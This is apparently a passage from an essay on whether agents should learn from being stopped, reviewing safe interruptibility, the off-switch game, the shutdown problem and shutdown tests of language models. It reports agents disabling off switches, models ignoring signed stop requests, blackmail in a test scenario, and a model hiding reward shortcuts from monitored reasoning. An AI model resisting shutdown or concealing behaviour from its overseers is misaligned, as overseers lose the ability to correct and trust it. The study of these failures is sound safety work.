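What people are asked to judge may matter more. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it shows them but only 3% of its requests to run single commands. Plans probably contain more to disagree with, but people also seem to think more about one decision on a whole plan than about the fiftieth decision on a command. In the survey of developers, 65% wanted a check-in before changes to critical, production or security-sensitive code, so they were also asking for fewer and more important questions.

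Anthropic now relies mostly on an automatic check to stop dangerous commands, rather than on helping people decide better. In the experiment, the check blocked 89% of the commands, including 800 that a tester had approved, while testers caught only six that it missed. In August 2026 the company began making the check the default for most individual and team users. It still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to production systems.

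### What badly timed stops teach

A program that learns from stops also learns from the steps where the observer lets the agent continue. When 86% of testers approve a dangerous command, the program correctly concludes that such commands rarely get the agent stopped. This conclusion accurately predicts the observer's behaviour but is a badly wrong estimate of what the observer wants, and an agent that plans with it will run the command whenever the reward is large enough. More data from the same tired observers would only make the program more confident in it.

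Unnecessary stops make the agent too cautious. Suppose a passenger has seen one crash and now stops the car whenever another vehicle comes close. The program will assign a penalty to being near other vehicles, and the car will hang back even where overtaking is safe.

Better-informed observers should therefore make better teachers, but Menkes and colleagues' method would need changes before it could be used in training. A summary describes one fixed policy, while a learning agent's policy changes with every update, so the observer would need new summaries as training went on. Each new summary could also change the observer's standard for stopping the agent, in which case the program would be fitting one set of costs to stops made under several standards.

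## Should an agent learn from being stopped, or act as if it could not happen?

In the TerMDP, the agent learns from the stops what Tennenholtz and colleagues call "latent human utilities", and the survival discount gives it a reason to act on them.

The same incentive also supports the opposing view, that interruptions should leave the agent's learning untouched so that it never has anything to gain by preventing one. If an agent loses reward whenever somebody stops it, it gains by making stops less likely, and behaving better is only one way to do that. According to Arbital's *Utility indifference*, an agent that pursues goals, and understands that it can't fulfil them once it is switched off, will by default use whatever options it has to lower the chance of a successful switch-off.

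### Keeping interruptions out of the task

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person has to shut the robot down and bring it in. Ignoring the time spent walking, a trip outside is then worth only 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay indoors. Its owner wanted to keep it dry, not to change its job. It would be worse if the robot learned to disable its stop button instead.

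Their solution is to treat an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's own behaviour, rather than as something that happens in its environment. An interruption scheme has three parts:

- a rule I, which gives the chance that the agent should be interrupted after a given history
- an interruption policy, which says what the agent does while interrupted, such as standing still
- a cap θ, which limits the chance that an interruption takes effect and rises towards 1 over time

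At each step, the agent follows the interruption policy with probability θ × I, and otherwise follows its own base policy. The base policy is safely interruptible if, for every rule I and every interruption policy, some schedule for θ makes its value approach that of the best policy for a world without interruptions. The definition compares these values along the history that the interrupted agent experiences. This means the agent should eventually choose actions as if nobody would interrupt it again, however often people have done so before.

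The interruption rule, I, can depend on the whole history, so the definition covers a passenger who counts lane changes. Orseau and Armstrong restrict the rule to the current state when they analyse ordinary decision processes, but mainly to simplify the proofs. They note that a rule that depends on history wouldn't break the Markov assumption, because it affects what the agent does and not how the environment responds. The passenger's memory makes the TerMDP much harder because the agent has to predict the passenger, which a safely interruptible agent doesn't try to do.

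The cap θ is the probability that the agent obeys once somebody has pressed the button. It is kept below 1 because an agent that is always interrupted at the same place never finds out what lies beyond it. Under one schedule that Orseau and Armstrong allow, θ = 1 − 1/log t, the agent still ignores 7% of presses after a million steps and 5% after a billion. Other constants in the schedule make these percentages much smaller, but then the agent explores more slowly. Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether θ could approach 1 faster without losing the guarantee.

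### Why Q-learning passes and Sarsa needs a change

Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard algorithms that store a table of values Q(s,a), each estimating the reward from taking action a in state s and carrying on from there. After every step, the algorithm moves the entry for the latest action towards a target:

- Q-learning: r + γ × max over a′ of Q(s′,a′)
- Sarsa: r + γ × Q(s′,a′), where a′ is the action the agent really takes next

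An interruption changes the action the agent takes next. It therefore affects Sarsa's target but not Q-learning's.

Orseau and Armstrong prove the difference with a small example. An agent at home can stay there for a reward of 0.9 or go out for a reward of 1. Once out, it earns another 1 if left alone, but an interruption forces it to take an action that earns 0. With γ = 0.5 and no interruptions, the best policy earns 1 at every step, so both states are worth 2.

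Suppose both tables already hold the correct values for this uninterrupted task, and a person then starts interrupting the agent half the times it goes out. Q-learning's target for going out is always 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2. Sarsa's target is 2 when nobody interferes and 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5 after an interruption, which averages 1.75. Staying at home has a target of 1.9 under both algorithms, so Q-learning keeps going out while Sarsa learns to stay at home.

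Safe-Sarsa fixes this with a one-line change. When a person interrupts the agent, the algorithm computes its target with an action drawn from the agent's own policy instead of the forced action. The target for going out is then 2 again, and Orseau and Armstrong prove that Safe-Sarsa is safely interruptible.

None of this works if training treats the stop as termination, as the TerMDP does. The target for the last action is then just the reward r under both algorithms, so even Q-learning learns to avoid stops. To prevent this, the designer also has to present the stop as a forced action or treat it as truncation.

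The proofs for Q-learning and Safe-Sarsa assume a finite environment in which the agent can reach any state from any other and keeps trying every action. Orseau and Armstrong also prove a weaker version of safe interruptibility for an idealised agent that learns to behave well, on average over time, in any deterministic computable environment. They offer this agent as a counterexample to the idea that a sufficiently intelligent agent must resist being shut down. No real computer could run it, so the proof shows only that intelligence and indifference to interruption are compatible.

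Two gaps matter more in practice. Orseau and Armstrong couldn't say whether policy-search methods, the family that includes TermPG, can easily be made safely interruptible. They also point out that indifference is the wrong goal for scheduled interruptions. A robot that shuts down at 2 a.m. every night should put down whatever it is carrying just before then, but it will never learn to do so if it acts as though the shutdown won't happen.

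### The training method decides

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, widen the question to anything that changes an agent's actions, including a supervisor's override, a damaged motor or a safety filter. Their Modified-Action Markov Decision Process adds a function P_A(a | π, s) to an ordinary Markov decision process. The function gives the probability that action a is carried out in state s when the agent's policy is π. Because it can depend on the entire policy, it can describe a supervisor who checks how the agent would behave in other states before letting it proceed.

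In an ordinary decision process, the usual training objectives all lead to the same best policy. Langlois and Everitt prove that this is no longer true when something modifies the agent's actions. They also test four algorithms on two small grid worlds. In one, a supervisor may halt the agent unless it first disables its off switch. In the other, the agent can drink a bottle of whisky for a small reward, after which many of its moves are random.

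| Algorithm | What it learns from | Disables the off switch? | Drinks the whisky? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | The best next action | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | The next action its own policy would choose | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | The next action actually carried out | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategy | Total reward only | Yes | No |

Virtual Sarsa makes the same change as Safe-Sarsa. It learns about the policy it follows and still ignores interference. This refutes an earlier explanation, that an algorithm ignores interference if it learns about a different policy from the one it follows.

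No algorithm got both tasks right. An agent that ignores changes to its actions leaves its off switch alone, but it also ignores damage to itself. Langlois and Everitt say that an agent can behave well in both cases only if the designer decides which changes count as modified actions and which count as part of the world. So the designer still has to decide which interventions the agent should learn from. The TerMDP makes no such distinction, because it treats every stop as part of the world.

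A third experiment gave the agent a reward with an exploitable flaw and a supervisor who aborted the task if there were signs of exploitation. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa kept trying to exploit the flaw, got caught and earned little reward. The evolution strategy earned the most by passing the supervisor's check while exploiting the flaw. Langlois and Everitt argue that the low-scoring agents are preferable because they make the mistake in the reward obvious to whoever is watching. I think this is the best practical argument for ignoring stops, though it rests on one toy task.

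### A reason to accept being stopped

*The Off-Switch Game* (2017) takes a different route. Instead of hiding stops from the agent, it describes an agent that wants them. A robot is considering an action whose value to a person, U, it doesn't know. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the person, who does know U, either lets it go ahead or switches it off. The robot cares only about what is good for the person, so its three options are worth:

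- acting at once: E[U]
- switching itself off: 0
- waiting: E[max(U, 0)]

The robot never does worse by waiting than by acting at once or switching itself off, because the person blocks the action when it would be bad. Suppose the action is worth +10 with a probability of 60% and −10 otherwise. Acting at once is worth 2 on average and waiting is worth 6. The robot has no reason to disable its off switch, since the switch prevents actions that are bad by the robot's own objective.

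*The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) attributes the same idea to the computer scientist Stuart Russell: a system unsure of its goal has much less reason to resist correction, because its model of the goal may be wrong.

But this reason weakens as the robot becomes more confident. Suppose the person makes the wrong decision with probability e. In the example, waiting is worth 6 − 10e, which beats acting at once only if e is below 40%. If the robot is 95% sure that the action is good, waiting is better only if the person errs less than 5% of the time. When a good action gains as much as a bad one loses, the robot should defer only while the person's error rate is lower than its own estimated chance of being wrong. If the robot learns well, that estimate will eventually fall below most people's error rate.

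That might be acceptable if the robot's confidence were always justified. But the calculation uses the robot's own beliefs, so a robot that is 99% sure has equally little reason to wait whether or not it is right. The off switch matters most when the robot is confidently wrong, and in that case this argument for leaving the switch alone fails.

The game also assumes that the robot's objective is already to do what is good for the person. The TerMDP's agent maximizes its task reward, which is never negative, so a stop can only lose it reward, even when the agent is certain that the stop is justified. Making the agent less certain about the passenger's tastes wouldn't change that.

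### Training agents to accept shutdown

Philosophers and computer scientists now usually call this the shutdown problem. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes the philosopher Elliott Thornley's version, in which an agent should shut down when somebody presses a shutdown button, and should not try to prevent or cause the press. The paper drops the requirement that the agent not try to cause the press, because an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe perhaps ought to encourage its own shutdown.

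Thornley has proved three theorems about how hard this is. *The Law of Stop* (2026) summarises them as showing that agents that meet seemingly modest conditions on rational choice will often try to prevent or cause the pressing of the button, even when they must give something up to do so.

One line of work therefore changes the agent's goal so that it loses no reward by being stopped. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) bases the reward for accepting a stop on the reward the agent would expect if it could prevent the stop without penalty. In a small grid world with a reward of 32 for reaching a goal, agents trained this way accepted shutdown requests, while agents under the other training set-ups accepted them less than 10% of the time. A fixed bonus for accepting shutdown did badly even at 128, four times the reward for the goal. The agents mostly just walked to the goal, so they probably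 never learned that the bonus was there, although in theory a bonus of that size should have been very attractive.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* also describes 2026 work by Cullen and colleagues, who trained grid-world agents to be neutral about how long they run. The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer proposes an agent whose main goal is to be switched off. A weak agent can't achieve this, so it does the useful work assigned to it as a secondary goal. An agent that could defeat its containment would shut itself down. *The Law of Stop* objects that the scheme protects people only if developers then stop building stronger systems.

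The agents people use today are language models, and researchers have mostly tested whether these models stop rather than trained them to. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) insert a shutdown request into a recording of an agent at work and see how a model responds. They ran 63,000 such tests on seven models, using two sets of benchmark tasks and the real coding sessions collected for *SWE-chat*. The models could check a digital signature to tell whether the request came from their operator. Orseau and Armstrong had mentioned signed messages as a possible stop signal ten years earlier, because they never meant to let just anyone interrupt an agent.

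With the check available, models failed to stop in 3.6% of tests on Terminal-Bench 2, 0.8% on the other benchmark and 1.4% on the real sessions. The table covers only Terminal-Bench 2. In the last column, the request to stop was planted in a file or query result that the agent read during its task, so the agent should not have stopped.

| Model | Failed to stop, check available | Failed to stop, no check | Stopped for a planted request |
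|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Much of what looks like resistance in the middle column is probably caution about who sent the request. Fable 5 ignored 23% of unsigned requests but none of the signed ones, and it almost never obeyed a planted one. Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed nearly every request, including ones it should have ignored, so a low rate of resistance is not good in itself.

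But in the real coding sessions, 61% of the failures came after the model had confirmed that the signature was genuine, so doubt about the sender doesn't explain every failure. Some models said that the task came first, or that they were nearly finished. Kimi K3 treated a token-budget warning that told it to stop at once as a reason to hurry and apply its fix. Biyani and colleagues caution that these stated reasons don't establish the real ones.

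On the SWE-bench Verified benchmark, the failure rate rose from 0.3% near the start of a recording to 1.2% near the end. We would expect this rise if training rewards finished tasks. An agent that earns a point per step would show the opposite pattern, because it loses the most points when stopped early. But on Terminal-Bench the rate peaked in the middle and was low at the end, so rewarding finished tasks is at best a partial explanation.

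The tests also measure only whether a model keeps typing commands after it is asked to stop, not whether it tries to prevent people from stopping it. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* cites Anthropic's research on this more active kind of resistance, in which a model resorted to blackmail in a test scenario. Better training data cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. That is a large improvement, but a 19% failure rate would still be unacceptable in a stop button. *The Law of Stop* concludes that a stop can't be assured from inside the agent, and that regulators should rely on permissions and external controls that work without its cooperation.

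### Pleasing the observer, or only appearing to

Learning from stops may still be sound when the agent cannot interfere with them. In the TerMDP, the observer judges what actually happens, so avoiding stops is the same as behaving as the observer wishes.

When the observer sees only part of the agent's behavior, avoiding stops can differ from avoiding what the observer minds. If a passenger notices only some of the hard braking, the penalty the program learns for braking depends on both how much the passenger minds it and how often the passenger notices it. The agent can lower its risk of being stopped by getting the passenger to mind less or notice less, and the survival discount rewards both equally.

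If stops become rarer after some action, TermPG's cost networks give that action a low or negative cost, whether it made the passenger happier or just less able to judge. The stops don't show which of these happened, so the model treats both as courtesies.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports a similar result in a language model at Google. A training run accidentally penalised the model for shortcuts visible in its written reasoning, the text in which it works through a problem before answering. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, while the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

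Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), also reports that signs of shortcuts in the solutions themselves became 26% more common during the run. If those signs track real shortcuts, there were 126 shortcuts at the end for every 100 at the start, and the number the model did not mention rose from about 11 to about 46. In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which suggests that the penalty caused the change.

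This was one small run, separate from any production model, and it penalized text rather than stopping the agent. But both training signals have the same weakness, because they depend on what the observer can see. An agent trained on either gets better at whatever makes the observer object less often, and in this run objections became rarer while the agent's behaviour got worse.

### What each approach needs from the observer

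Learning from stops works only if the observer sees what matters, objects to the right things and stops the agent in good faith. Tennenholtz and colleagues warn that observers may be biased or adversarial, and their algorithm has no defence against either. If pranksters stop a delivery robot every time it gives way to a pedestrian, it will learn that giving way is something to avoid.

An agent that learns nothing from being stopped depends less on the observer's judgement, but the observer has to keep stopping it. The warehouse robot will go out in the rain for as long as it works there, and somebody will have to fetch it half the time. The observer also has to be present for every dangerous moment, because the agent never learns to avoid the situations that lead to a stop.

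The deeper disagreement is about whether the designer's reward is correct. Orseau and Armstrong assume it is, so a stop can only distort it. Tennenholtz and colleagues use stops to supply what the reward leaves out. If the reward omits the passenger's dislike of lane changes, a safely interruptible car will keep changing lanes to get around every truck, however many trips the passenger cuts short.

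The more accurate assumption varies from case to case. A shop should learn from the customers who leave. But when an operator halts a robot arm to protect somebody's hand, the halt is a safety control, and it should keep working even if the robot would earn more reward without it.

A designer can also try to let the agent learn from stops without giving it a reason to prevent them. The program would estimate the hidden costs from the stops, subtract them from the reward, and treat the stops themselves as truncation. The car would then lose reward for each lane change but not for the stop, so it would have a reason to drive differently but not to keep the passenger from ending the trip. TermPG's cost-penalty variant estimates and subtracts the costs, but it keeps the survival discount, so the agent still loses all the reward that would have followed a stop. Even the full version would need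 someone to decide how much reward to subtract for each unit of irritation. The estimated costs would also leave out whatever the passenger didn't notice, so the car would still be rewarded for not being noticed.
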